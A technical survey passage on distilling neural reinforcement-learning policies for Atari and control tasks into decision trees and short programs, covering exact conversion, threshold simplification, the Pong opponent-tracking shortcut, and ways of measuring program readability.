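A tree built this way from a network with n hidden neurons has 2ⁿ paths, before adding the tests that compare actions. Ten neurons give 1,024 paths, and 32 give about 4.3 billion. The layer sizes of the Atari network of Mnih and colleagues add up to 9,248 ReLU neurons, so its number of paths would have 2,784 digits. The network is much smaller than the tree because the tree's paths share the network's weights. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) used this sharing to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves by training M neurons.

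Most paths in such a tree are impossible because no input can satisfy all their tests. With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer splits the input plane along a straight line, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions, far fewer than 2⁶⁴. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, check each branch as they build the tree and leave out those that no input can reach. They converted each of their MountainCar and cart-pole controllers in under a minute. The resulting trees sped up formal verification by a factor of up to 21 on MountainCar and up to 2 on cart-pole.

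This reduction shrinks as the number of inputs grows. With the twelve inputs of object-centric Pong, a single layer of 64 neurons can create up to about four trillion regions. Trained networks generally use far fewer, and an agent visits only some of those. Orfanos trained networks with 32 hidden neurons on eight control tasks and kept only the paths that came up during play, which left roughly 240 to 6,200 depending on the task. That is far fewer than the 4.3 billion possible paths, but still far too many to read, and every test on them can involve all the inputs.

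In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extend the exact conversion to convolutional networks, the type that Atari agents use to process images. They warn that the trees may be too complex to understand and that scaling may remain a problem for image tasks. They use the tree to calculate how much each input contributes to the output, rather than asking people to read it.

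Penalising large weights during training pushes many of them towards zero, which makes simpler tests possible. Orfanos tried this with a single layer of 16 neurons on a molecule-classification task. About 40 per cent of the weights fell below 0.00001, compared with under 1 per cent without the penalty, and the accuracy was the same. The benefit is mostly limited to the first layer, because tests for later neurons combine many earlier weights.

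### Different numbers, same behaviour

Unlike CART's, the thresholds in an exact tree come from the network, but a different training run could have produced other numbers. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks on the same examples of optimal play, changing only the random starting weights. They then used a verification tool to construct every state each network could reach and the transitions between them. Some networks behaved identically throughout but differed in which inputs most influenced their outputs. Exact trees made from two such networks would contain different tests for the same behaviour.

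*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) credits Leo Breiman with bringing the term "Rashomon effect" into this field in 2001, to describe sets of models with similar error rates. The staircase above is a decision tree with paddle thresholds at 10, 20, 30 and so on, and ball thresholds at 5, 15, 25 and so on. Swapping the roles of the two variables gives another tree with the same size and the same maximum error of 5 pixels, but no tests in common with the first. Both trees approximate "the ball is above the paddle", so the first tree's paddle threshold of 70 is just a result of how that tree was constructed.

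An easy way to check a threshold is to fit several trees to fresh samples from the same teacher. A threshold that stays near the same value in all of them is more likely to reflect the teacher or the game than one that moves around. Even a stable threshold may not affect play, and the only way to find out is to change it.

### Rounding the thresholds and replaying the game

The most direct test is to round the thresholds, play the game again from the same starting positions, and compare the scores. If the scores match, one can round more coarsely until the score drops. Rounding one threshold at a time shows which ones the play depends on. The rounding has to suit the range of each variable. In Pong, rounding to the nearest whole number moves a threshold by at most half a pixel, but in MountainCar it turns every velocity threshold into 0.

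Orfanos gives a successful example from a version of MountainCar in which the car can vary the strength of its push. The extracted program had one test and two leaves:

```
if -2.2 - 3.8*p + 114.3*v <= 0:
    push = -6.1
else:
    push = -102.3 - 169.8*p + 5116.5*v
```

The game limits the push to between −1 and 1, so nearly all of these numbers amount to full force. At position −0.5, the program starts to push right at a velocity of about 0.0034. Orfanos replaced the test with v ≤ 0 and the two leaves with −1 and 1, so that the program pushes in the direction of motion. The average score went from 92.8 to 92.2, where 90 counts as solving the task, so the original program's seven constants added almost nothing to this simpler rule.

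A second example, from LunarLander, needed more than rounding. The original tree had three tests and scored 249.1. Orfanos refitted the two lower tests with a method that favours few variables, and the simplified tree scored 246.8. One of the new tests fires the main engine if the craft's downward speed is more than about half its height, in the game's units, and the other turns the engines off once a leg touches the ground. The top test still combined eight variables, and Orfanos suggested only that it might relate to horizontal position.

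Simplifying a policy can also ruin it. Orfanos cites soft decision trees, which can be trained gradually because they blend the outputs of all their leaves. Converting them to ordinary trees replaces the blend with hard branches, which lowered the average score on LunarLander from 97.8 to −88.0.

How much harm a small change does depends on how well later actions can correct it, as in DAgger's guarantee. If a rounded threshold leaves a Pong paddle two pixels off, the program can correct it on the next frame, but a lander that fires its engine slightly late may arrive too fast for any later action to help. *ReShap* (2026) describes a linear imitation of a PPO agent on LunarLander whose errors accumulated until the craft crashed, earning −258 per cent of the teacher's return. In the same game, a tree agreed with a DQN teacher in 78 per cent of states and earned 46 per cent of its return, while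 a logistic regression agreed in 73 per cent and earned 198 per cent. The number of actions a rounded threshold changes is therefore a poor guide to how much the rounding reduces the return.

Theory does not provide a shortcut. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, derive a bound on how much return a simpler policy can lose. One of its two terms is

γ / (2(1 − γ)³) · d²

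where d is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the fraction equals 495,000. The bound assumes that total return cannot exceed 100, so a difference of 0.01 already allows a loss of almost half of it. A rounded tree that picks a different action in just one state has a difference of 2, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be zero, but only playing the game will show it.

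*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* applies the same replay test to whole branches. Its most successful method counts how often play passes through each node, removes a batch of the least-visited nodes and runs the game again. If the average reward falls too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately. The replay is essential because some rarely visited nodes handle emergencies. On cart-pole, the method could cut the tree to six leaves without losing performance. A version of LunarLander with continuous engine power gave less orderly results:

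| Leaves | Average reward | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

The tree with 32 leaves did much better than the one with 116, and removing one more leaf lowered the score by 38 points. Some of this may be luck, since scores vary widely from game to game. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 100, it takes about 800 games with each tree before a difference of 10 points is twice its standard error. Using the same starting positions for both trees can reduce that number. Testing rounded thresholds on only a few dozen games could easily lead someone to accept a harmful change or reject a harmless one.

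Pruning leaves the remaining thresholds at full precision, so even the six-leaf cart-pole tree has five numbers that may have more digits than the task needs. The pruning experiments and Orfanos's work both covered control problems and simulated robots, and neither tested how far an Atari tree's thresholds can move before its score drops.

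## INTERPRETER: short programs that compare objects on the Atari screen

INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, turns a neural policy into a short Python program. A decision tree with axis-parallel tests, which each compare one variable with a constant, needs about 31 tests to approximate the condition that the ball is above the paddle. INTERPRETER gives the tree-building algorithm the differences between object positions, so one test can compare the ball with the paddle. Some of its Atari programs outscore the networks they imitate, so they cannot be exact copies, and it is unclear how much they reveal about those networks.

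### From object positions to a Python file

OCAtari, software by Delfosse and colleagues, provides the positions of the objects in the last two frames, which make up twelve numbers in Pong.

INTERPRETER first masks every number that never changes. The paddles in Pong only move up and down, so it masks their horizontal positions, leaving eight numbers. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and picks up divers, masking reduces 172 numbers to 54. The method also removes redundant actions, such as "left with fire" in Pong, which moves the paddle the same way as "left".

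It then adds the difference between every pair of remaining numbers. Eight numbers give 28 differences. One is the paddle's vertical position minus the ball's. Another is the ball's current horizontal position minus its previous one, which is negative when the ball is moving left. A single test on that difference replaces the 79 tests that an axis-parallel tree may need to determine the ball's direction.

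The number of differences grows with the square of the number of inputs. For Seaquest, the full list of inputs would give 14,706 differences and the masked list gives 1,431. Without masking, the extraction ran out of memory on games with many objects, such as Kangaroo, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and Kohler and colleagues recorded those runs as random play. So part of the benefit they found from masking is that it allowed the extraction to finish.

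INTERPRETER trains with DAgger for ten rounds of 10,000 steps each and fits the trees with CART. If the teacher has Q-values, INTERPRETER also weights the states as Q-DAgger does. The experimenter limits the program's length by setting a maximum number of leaves before training. Bastani and colleagues limited tree depth instead, which is a much looser restriction because a tree 16 levels deep can have up to 65,536 leaves.

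At the end, the method picks the tree that plays best, converts it into Python and merges branches that lead to the same action.

### A program for Pong, read aloud

Kohler and colleagues print a program for Pong that scores 15.5 out of a possible 21. Slightly condensed, and with movements in place of the joystick directions, it looks like this:

```
if Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.59:
    if Ball.x <= -0.61:               move up
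    elif Player.y - Ball.y <= -0.81:  move down
    else:                             stay still
elif Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25:               move down
    else:                             move up
elif Player.y - Ball.y > -0.43 and Ball.x - Ball.y > -0.20:
    move up
else:
    stay still
```

The agent's paddle is on the right side of the screen. Since y increases down the screen, Player.y − Ball.y becomes more negative the farther the paddle is above the ball. All positions are in rescaled units, which can be converted back to pixels.

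The program is easiest to follow when the ball is on the agent's side, with Ball.x above 0.05. If Player.y − Ball.y is −0.81 or less, the paddle is too high and moves down. If the difference is between −0.81 and −0.43, the paddle stays still. If it is greater than −0.43, the paddle is too low and normally moves up. The paddle therefore tracks the ball with some tolerance, but this rule is spread over three thresholds in different parts of the program. The tolerance band is not centred on zero, which may be an effect of the rescaling. The offset may also help the agent score, because the opponent easily returns balls hit with the middle of the paddle, and the winning shots come off its edges.

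The exception is the test Ball.x − Ball.y > −0.20, which subtracts the ball's vertical position from its horizontal position, a calculation no player would think to make. The test's boundary is a diagonal line from the upper left of the screen to the lower right, and the paddle doesn't move up when the ball is on or below that line.

When the ball is on the opponent's side, the program mostly uses the position of the opponent's paddle. Unless the agent's paddle is already far above the ball, it moves down if the opponent's paddle is in the upper part of the screen and up if the opponent's paddle is lower. The agent therefore heads for the opposite end of the screen from its opponent, possibly because a ball that leaves the opponent at a steep angle often arrives there, though the program contains no explanation.

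A person can work through all of this in a few minutes, which nobody could do with VIPER's 769 nodes. But it still takes some effort to see that −0.59, −0.81 and −0.43 belong to one idea, and the rule about the opponent is easy to understand but not sensible. Longer programs are worse. The 32-node program for Seaquest contains tests such as Shark_0.y − Submarine_1.prev_x > 1.24, which compares the height of a shark with the earlier horizontal position of an enemy submarine. CART tries every difference and picks the one that best separates the examples, whether or not the two quantities are related.

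### Results on eight Atari games

Programs with 16 nodes outscored their PPO teachers on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, and programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the teachers on six of the eight games. On the simulated robots, INTERPRETER matched the teachers on half-cheetah and Swimmer, but it could not control the one-legged Hopper or the two-legged Walker2d.

Axis-parallel trees did not come close to the teachers on any of the eight games. A tree with 64 nodes has only about 31 tests, and in Pong the staircase for a single comparison could use all of them. This result applies to small trees that receive raw positions, so it doesn't contradict Bastani and colleagues, whose axis-parallel trees also received the ball's velocity and played Pong well with 127 nodes and perfectly with 769.

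The oblique trees also did poorly on Tennis, which resembles Pong except that the players also move up and down the court and change ends. Kohler and colleagues got a better result by splitting the game by hand. They extracted one 32-node program for play above the net and another for play below it, and chose between them with the test player.y − enemy.y > 0. The pair outscored a single 64-node program of about the same total size.

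CART could have found this split by itself, because player.y − enemy.y was one of the differences it could choose from. But CART chooses each test by how well it separates the actions immediately, and a test for the side of the court may separate them very little until further tests follow. The researchers list this greedy choice of tests as a limitation of their method.

A further result concerns the weighting that VIPER adds to DAgger. Bastani and colleagues had found that weighted training gave much smaller trees for Pong. In the standard Atari version of the game, Kohler and colleagues found that trees of the same size played about equally well on average with or without the weights. They offer three possible reasons:

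- The weights may only help when the teacher has accurate Q-values. The Atari teachers here were PPO networks, which have none.
- Oblique tests may make the trees so compact that the weights have little left to save.
- Limiting the number of leaves may do what the weights did for trees with a limit on depth.

No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. On simpler control tasks, the two procedures also reduced the weighted loss about equally with DQN teachers, which do have Q-values, but some of those teachers had not finished learning. VIPER's weighting may still be useful in its original setting, with a well-trained DQN teacher and axis-parallel tests.

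### Pong agents that follow the wrong paddle

The test on Enemy.y in the Pong program points to a flaw that the same research group had already found in other Pong agents. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoBots, or successive concept bottleneck agents. A concept bottleneck is a stage where a model can pass on only quantities that people have defined and named. SCoBots have two, one for objects and their properties, followed by one for relations between objects, such as distance and velocity. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER then distils it into a decision tree.

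The researchers followed the tree's path for one state of Pong and saw that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The tree largely ignored the ball. They then watched the opponent and noticed that its paddle follows the ball with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions in every tenth frame, and found a 99.6 per cent correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball. An agent can therefore play well by lining up with the opponent. The researchers also think the opponent's paddle is a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

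Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, had not revealed the problem. For Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. The maps show which objects matter but not how the network uses them.

Delfosse and colleagues tested their suspicion by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and ordinary networks trained on the screen image fell to the level of random play. This is strong but not quite conclusive evidence, since a network might fail simply because it was never trained on a screen without an opponent.

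A second test, called LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent visible. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, explain how it works. The software reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory, and whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, it overwrites the opponent's height with the previous value. The opponent then stands still until the agent has returned the ball, which should not trouble a player who watches the ball. The researchers ran the test on six agents that had learned from the screen with different algorithms. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the games:

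| Training algorithm | Standard Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six networks went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA barely changed, although it was a weaker player to begin with. The shortcut is common but not inevitable, so finding it in one network doesn't prove that another relies on it.

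Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to other games and recruited about 130 people to play 15 of them. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes before playing both versions. People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, which supports the claim that the changes make the games easier. Most of the trained agents did much worse on the altered versions.

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, a separate 2025 paper, found the same flaw without using a decision tree. It trained small networks on a custom version of Pong and penalised connections until most of them disappeared. One network won every game with 37 parameters (weights and other trained constants), compared with 435 for a network trained without the penalty. With so few connections left, the researchers could see that the network relied on the opponent's position. When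 they trained new networks without that information, some still won every game, so the shortcut is not necessary for winning.

### Changing the inputs, the rule or the reward

The two methods allow different fixes for the flaw. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new SCoBots scored 17.5 in standard Pong, up from 17.2, and could also play against an invisible opponent.

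Kohler and colleagues replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y in the program's one test that involves the opponent and left everything else unchanged, including the threshold of 0.25. Without retraining, the edited program played standard Pong as well as before, and its score no longer dropped in LazyEnemy. The edit worked because the two heights are almost interchangeable in ordinary play, so the same threshold suited both. Replacing a variable with a less similar one would probably require a new threshold too.

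The researchers' edit to the Seaquest program adds behaviour that the teacher lacked. According to the game's manual, players should retrieve divers, but the agent earned its points by shooting enemies and rarely brought anyone to the surface. The researchers put one rule at the top of the program, which sends the submarine up when the variable diver_0.x is positive. The share of games in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. The rule is easy to write, but the editor has to know the goal described in the manual and which variable shows that a diver is on board.

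Changing the reward is less predictable than editing a rule, which anyone can read before running it. The designer finds out what a new reward does only after training. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the lowest floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the retrained SCoBots completed the level every time. In Skiing, they first rewarded closeness to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between the flags. They had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

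### What a program that beats its teacher reveals

Two policies that choose actions with the same probabilities in every state earn the same expected reward. So if a program's expected reward is higher than its teacher's, the two must differ in some of the states that come up in play. The score does not show where they differ or why.

If a PPO agent samples its actions from the network's probabilities, it sometimes makes a move to which the network gives a low probability. A tree that always picks the network's most probable action avoids those moves, so it may score higher while still representing the network accurately. Alternatively, the tree may be too small to reproduce some complicated behavior of the network, and that behavior may have been bad. The tree would then play better because it leaves out part of what the network learned. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the tree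 with the network state by state, which means measuring fidelity as well as reward.

An extracted program may not reveal its teacher's reasons even when it always makes the same choices. Kohler and colleagues also applied INTERPRETER to a simple human rule for fertilising maize in a crop simulator, where the reasoning was known in advance. The rule gives three fixed amounts of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The extracted program chose the same amount as the rule every time, but none of its tests uses the date alone. The first test subtracts the number of days since sowing from a nitrogen value and compares the result with −17.5. An agronomist confirmed that the inputs the program relies on make sense, but someone who had only the program would have to work out that it fertilises on three fixed days.

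In Pong, the program with Enemy.y and the edited program with Ball.y would make almost the same choices in ordinary games, because the two heights are nearly always on the same side of the threshold. A fidelity score from such games could not be used to tell whether an agent follows the ball or its opponent. CART has the same problem because, given two inputs with a correlation above 99 per cent, it splits on the one that happens to separate the sample slightly better. A tree can therefore test the opponent's height even if the network uses the ball's, or the other way round.

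The SCoBots tree therefore only raised a suspicion about the networks. The evidence came from changing the game and watching them fail. Fidelity could be measured in the same way, by running the network and the program in LazyEnemy, where the two heights no longer move together, and counting how often the program still chooses the network's action. We learn much more about the network from a program that predicts its mistakes in a changed game than from one that matches it only in familiar states.

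For someone who only wants a good Pong player, a program that plays as well as the network, has no hidden dependence on the opponent and can be corrected is the better product, and its differences from the network are improvements. This view is reasonable, and the edits to Pong and Seaquest support it, but it applies only if the program replaces the network, since editing the program does not change a network that stays in use. The program also needs testing as a new agent. Blüml and colleagues found that tree-based SCoBots coped better with altered games than the other object-centric agents, losing less than 30 per cent of their performance on nine of 15 games, but still did much worse under many gameplay changes.

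### What people had to choose first

Kohler and colleagues describe INTERPRETER as working without human priors, but this is true only of the comparisons, since the method always adds every pairwise difference. OCAtari selects and names the objects. If its list for Seaquest leaves out the oxygen bar, for example, no rule can send the submarine up for air when the tank is nearly empty.

SCoBots depend on more choices, and the researchers made many of them separately for each game. They let the agent use the ball's projected path in Tennis but not in Pong, removed earlier positions in Boxing, and kept only the four nearest objects in Freeway. These choices matter more for trees than for networks. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree-based agents got worse in six of nine games, but the networks got worse only in Seaquest. A network can calculate a distance from two positions,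 while a tree with axis-parallel tests has to approximate it with many splits on single coordinates.

The object positions were also nearly perfect, because OCAtari reads them from the game's memory. To imitate a real vision system, the researchers hid 5 per cent of the objects at random and shifted positions by about three pixels. Networks trained on these inputs did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. The experiment did not test trees, and a three-pixel error could easily change the action of a tree whose thresholds are a few pixels apart.

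### Object-centric agents since 2024

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes agents that receive the screen image with its background removed. In Amidar, redrawing the player's character as a paint roller cut the score of an agent trained on the normal screen from 565 to 150, while the score of an agent that saw every object as a plain white shape went from 520 to 541. However, these object-based agents still had trouble when a game's rules changed.

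An object list doesn't remove the shortcut in Pong either, because the opponent's paddle is on the list too. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) makes this point and argues that agents need a causal model. The ball's position determines where the agent has to be, and the opponent's paddle only follows the ball. A person who deletes the opponent from the inputs is supplying that causal knowledge by hand.

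Some methods do without named objects, but this makes their programs harder to read. The Atari trees in *ReShap*, from November 2026, test 16 features, labelled F1 to F16, that a neural network calculates from the screen. A reader can't interpret a threshold on F7 until someone works out what F7 responds to. The printed trees are also only three levels deep, while the fidelity and reward figures are for the full trees, so the reader doesn't see the program that was scored.

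Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), members of the group behind OCAtari and SCoBots, argue in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that rules for choosing individual joystick actions soon become too complicated to read. In their system, NEXUS, the rules choose between skills, such as shooting an enemy or going to the surface, and a separate neural network carries out each skill. A language model uses the game's manual and the list of objects to propose the skills, write the rules and write a reward function for training each network.

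In the most readable version of NEXUS, the rules' conditions never overlap, so exactly one rule accounts for the choice of skill at any moment. This is too rigid when a submarine is low on oxygen and near an enemy. Another version allows several conditions to hold at once and uses a learned Q-function to choose among the skills they permit, which handles such conflicts but hides part of the reason for the choice. In Seaquest, ordinary agents mainly learned to shoot, while NEXUS agents learned the intended skills more evenly. NEXUS agents were also competitive with ordinary networks on reward.

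NEXUS largely avoids the problem of fidelity because its rules are part of the agent rather than an imitation of a finished network. But they cannot explain an already trained policy, and they describe behavior only at the level of skills. A rule such as "go to the surface if oxygen is low" explains why the submarine rises, but its path between the sharks still depends on a neural network's weights.

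## Measuring whether people can read an extracted program

A program with 16 nodes looks easier to read than a tree with 769, but judging by eye gives no way to compare a tree with a small network. Attempts to measure readability usually start from simulatability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) considers a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective. Lipton also distinguishes following one decision from understanding the whole model, because a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf.

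VIPER's tree for Pong is at most 16 levels deep, so a reader can check any single move with 16 comparisons or fewer, but learning how it plays in general means going through all 384 tests. A small network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons and six possible actions has 134 constants, about as many as the 127 thresholds of a tree with 128 leaves. A balanced tree of that size uses seven thresholds for each decision, whereas the network uses all 134 constants.

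### Forty thousand policies as plain Python

Kohler and colleagues (2025) approximated the two tasks with measurements that need no human readers. They used the time a program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. They distilled neural networks from a public collection into about 40,000 policies, of which 35,000 were for classic control problems such as cart-pole, 5,000 for simulated robots and only about 400 for Atari games. The distilled policies were linear rules, axis-parallel trees, oblique trees and small ReLU networks, and the trees had 4 to 128 nodes.

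Timing these models in their original form would mostly measure the software that runs them, because a library can run a long calculation in a single fast call. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python that carries out operations one at a time, as in the MountainCar policy with its nine constants, and called this unfolding. They ran all the unfolded programs on the same processors for 100 games each. Before unfolding, models of the same type got nearly the same scores regardless of size, which contradicts older evidence that people find some sizes of tree easier to interpret than others.

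After unfolding, trees did better than networks on time, but a network could do better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy had the best balance of reward and readability in every environment. By either measure, a network did best on LunarLander and a tree did best on Pong.

The Atari results are more limited but more relevant here. The study counted Pong, which had 20 state variables, as solved at an average of 14 points, and some fairly readable programs reached that score. More complicated programs did not necessarily do better, and Kohler and colleagues report that Pong even required a minimum level of readability. They suggest that simplicity prevents overfitting, though the larger networks may have been harder to train with standard settings. In Seaquest, which had 180 state variables, none of the distilled policies reached the 2,000 points that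 counted as solving it. This shows only that small distilled policies failed, and a readable program might still exist. The largest trees had 128 nodes, while VIPER needed 769 to win every point in Pong, a much simpler game.

VIPER's weighting of critical states had made little difference with PPO teachers, but the weighted method did best in the Atari runs, where the teachers were DQN networks. This fits the explanation that the weights help only when a teacher supplies Q-values, although the experimenters repeated each run only five times.

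To find out what makes a readable policy possible, Kohler and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict decision time and size from properties of the task. The number of state variables accounted for 81 per cent of the importance for decision time, but only 36 per cent for size. The next most important property for size, at 17 per cent, was the margin by which the teacher exceeded the score needed to solve the task.

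Part of the 81 per cent probably arises because a linear policy needs one coefficient for every combination of input and action, plus one constant per action. That makes 126 numbers for Pong and 3,258 for Seaquest, which has 18 actions. The program uses all of them at every step even if most of the inputs are irrelevant, whereas a tree can leave out inputs it doesn't need. The forest was also trained on only 16 tasks, so what looks like an effect of the number of variables could easily come from other differences between Atari games and cart-pole.

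Nobody read any of the 40,000 programs. Kohler and colleagues defend their measures by pointing out that the results agree with verification times for networks and with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. Those studies compared types of classification model. They support the claim that a tree is easier to follow than a network, but they do not show that people better understand the faster or shorter of two trees.

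### People with a policy in front of them

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of 15 people a decision tree, a rule list and a network, all policies for cart-pole. A rule list is a tree in which every test that succeeds leads straight to an action, so the reader goes down the list until a test succeeds. Participants traced each policy to find its action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was.

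Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished faster with both. The network they worked with was easier to follow than the full one, because the researchers had removed its activation functions and reduced its weights to zeros and ones to spare people the calculations. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. The results support the ranking by decision time, but they come from 15 people and a problem with only four state variables. They also provide little evidence about the effect of size, since nobody had to describe a whole policy.

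How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how well they can use it. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 participants recruited online predicted an agent's actions better from a decision tree or a program than from a text description, and the tree helped more. Yet they rated the text as more useful than either, and the program as the hardest to use. Participants with more computer science experience viewed trees and programs more favourably. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five ways of explaining a model's predictions outside games, and also found that people's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones helped them predict the model's behaviour.

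Two recent studies tested whether people could read a decision tree for an Atari policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* reports a study in which 30 people with training in reinforcement learning read a tree for Ms. Pac-Man, and its successor, *ReShap*, reports a study with 50. Participants worked out the tree's action in four states and then rated their trust in it. In one state, they had to check whether feature 12 (6,892.513) was at most 14,173.283, feature 4 (765.015) at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 (6,187.522) at most 6,694.608. All three conditions hold, so the answer is action 7.

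Participants can answer the questions correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing anything about the game. Both papers acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. Neither study gave participants another kind of program for comparison, so the results cannot support the earlier paper's claim that the method improves human understanding. The four questions in *ReShap* also fit the earlier paper's tree but not the tree printed in *ReShap*, which begins with a test on feature 13, because the questions give no value for that feature.

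Such studies are rare because they are expensive to run, since readers have to understand both programming and the task. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for assigning jobs to machines, describes them as human-readable but leaves user studies to future work. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures interpretability by the number of leaves and calls for user studies on which measures reflect human understanding.

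### Language models as readers

A language model is a much cheaper reader than a person. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, use one to explain a program in ordinary language and a second to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. Their LINT score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the reconstruction:

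LINT = average of B(original, reconstruction)

B can be, for example, the share of states in which both programs choose the same action. The explainer may mention numbers but must not go through the code line by line or use programming jargon. Otherwise, it could convey a neural network by listing its weights. A third model checks the explanation for jargon. Because language models' outputs vary between attempts, the second model makes five reconstructions and only the best one counts.

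To test the score, Bashir and colleagues needed programs whose readability they could assume. They paired each of ten ordinary C programs with a winning entry for the same task from a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 reconstructed all ten ordinary programs and none of the contest entries. They then inserted lines that had no effect on play into policies for MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game. Twenty of the policies came from a program-synthesis algorithm and ten from human programmers.

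| Version of the policy | Same action (synthesised) | Same match result (synthesised) | Same action (human-written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.5% | 84.0% | 98% |
| Some useless lines | 86.6% | 70.5% | 92% |
| More useless lines | 73.2% | 49.0% | 85% |

The result in the bottom row is worse than it looks, because a different policy picked at random from the same synthesised set chose the same action as the original 73.3 per cent of the time. So 23 useless lines were enough to make the explanation practically worthless by this measure. The redundant tests that CART leaves in extracted trees are similar clutter, which is a reason to remove them before a person or machine tries to read the tree.

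Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard, because a language model may know far more about strategy games than a beginner who hopes to learn from the program, or may not know the programming language. They also advise against training a system to maximise the score, which could reward explanations that covertly pass on the code. A model stronger than GPT-4 could probably rebuild some of the contest entries, which would raise their scores even though the programs were no easier for people to read.

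Another risk is that the second model relies on its training instead of the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) identifies this problem in tests where language models stand in for people. Bashir and colleagues checked for it by prompting a model to write a good MicroRTS policy without any explanation, and the results resembled the originals less than any other baseline did. Pong would be a harder case because almost any model has learned that the paddle should follow the ball, so it could reproduce much of a Pong program's behaviour even with a very poor explanation.

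### Two programs with the same score

None of these measurements was designed to tell a meaningful threshold from an arbitrary one. The following two programs for Pong, made up for comparison, have the same structure. In the first, `old_x` is the ball's previous horizontal position, `pad_y` is the height of the agent's paddle and `mid_y` is the middle of the field:

```
if ball_x < old_x:
    if pad_y < mid_y: move = "down"
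    else:             move = "up"
elif ball_y < pad_y:  move = "up"
else:                 move = "down"
```

The second has numbers in place of the three quantities on the right of the comparisons:

```
if ball_x < 101.5:
    if pad_y < 121.5: move = "down"
    else:             move = "up"
elif ball_y < 108.5:  move = "up"
else:                 move = "down"
```

The first program can be summarized in one sentence: the paddle returns to the middle while the ball is moving away and follows the ball when it approaches. Someone who has read that sentence can predict most moves without looking at the code again. The second program has no such summary, and its numbers do not correspond to anything in the game. It would probably play badly, since it ignores the paddle's position when the ball is on the agent's side.

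Both programs have three tests, four leaves and the same number of bytes. Each makes two comparisons per decision, so any difference in running time would be negligible. Replacing the names with `s[0]`, `s[1]` and so on, as Kohler and colleagues do in their printed example, would make the first program shorter. It would then count as more readable if measured in bytes, even though readers would have lost their only clue to what the numbers stand for.

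A user study based on tracing would not distinguish the two programs either, because people given the positions should find the action equally quickly and accurately in both, as they could in the Ms. Pac-Man tree. Asking a language model for the missing meaning does not necessarily help. *ReShap* includes a prompt for translating a tree's tests into a reason that makes sense in the game. For one state of Ms. Pac-Man, the printed answer is that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs.

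LINT would probably give both Pong programs a nearly perfect score, because its rules allow the explainer to mention numbers and three numbers are easy to pass on. It might be a better test with longer programs, such as the 31-test staircase that approximates "move up if the ball is above the paddle". If the explainer noticed the pattern, it could send just that rule, and the reconstruction would match the staircase in about 98 per cent of evenly spread states. Otherwise it would have to convey 31 thresholds in prose. No published experiment has tested this. The MicroRTS experiments changed the amount of useless code, not the meaning of the numbers.

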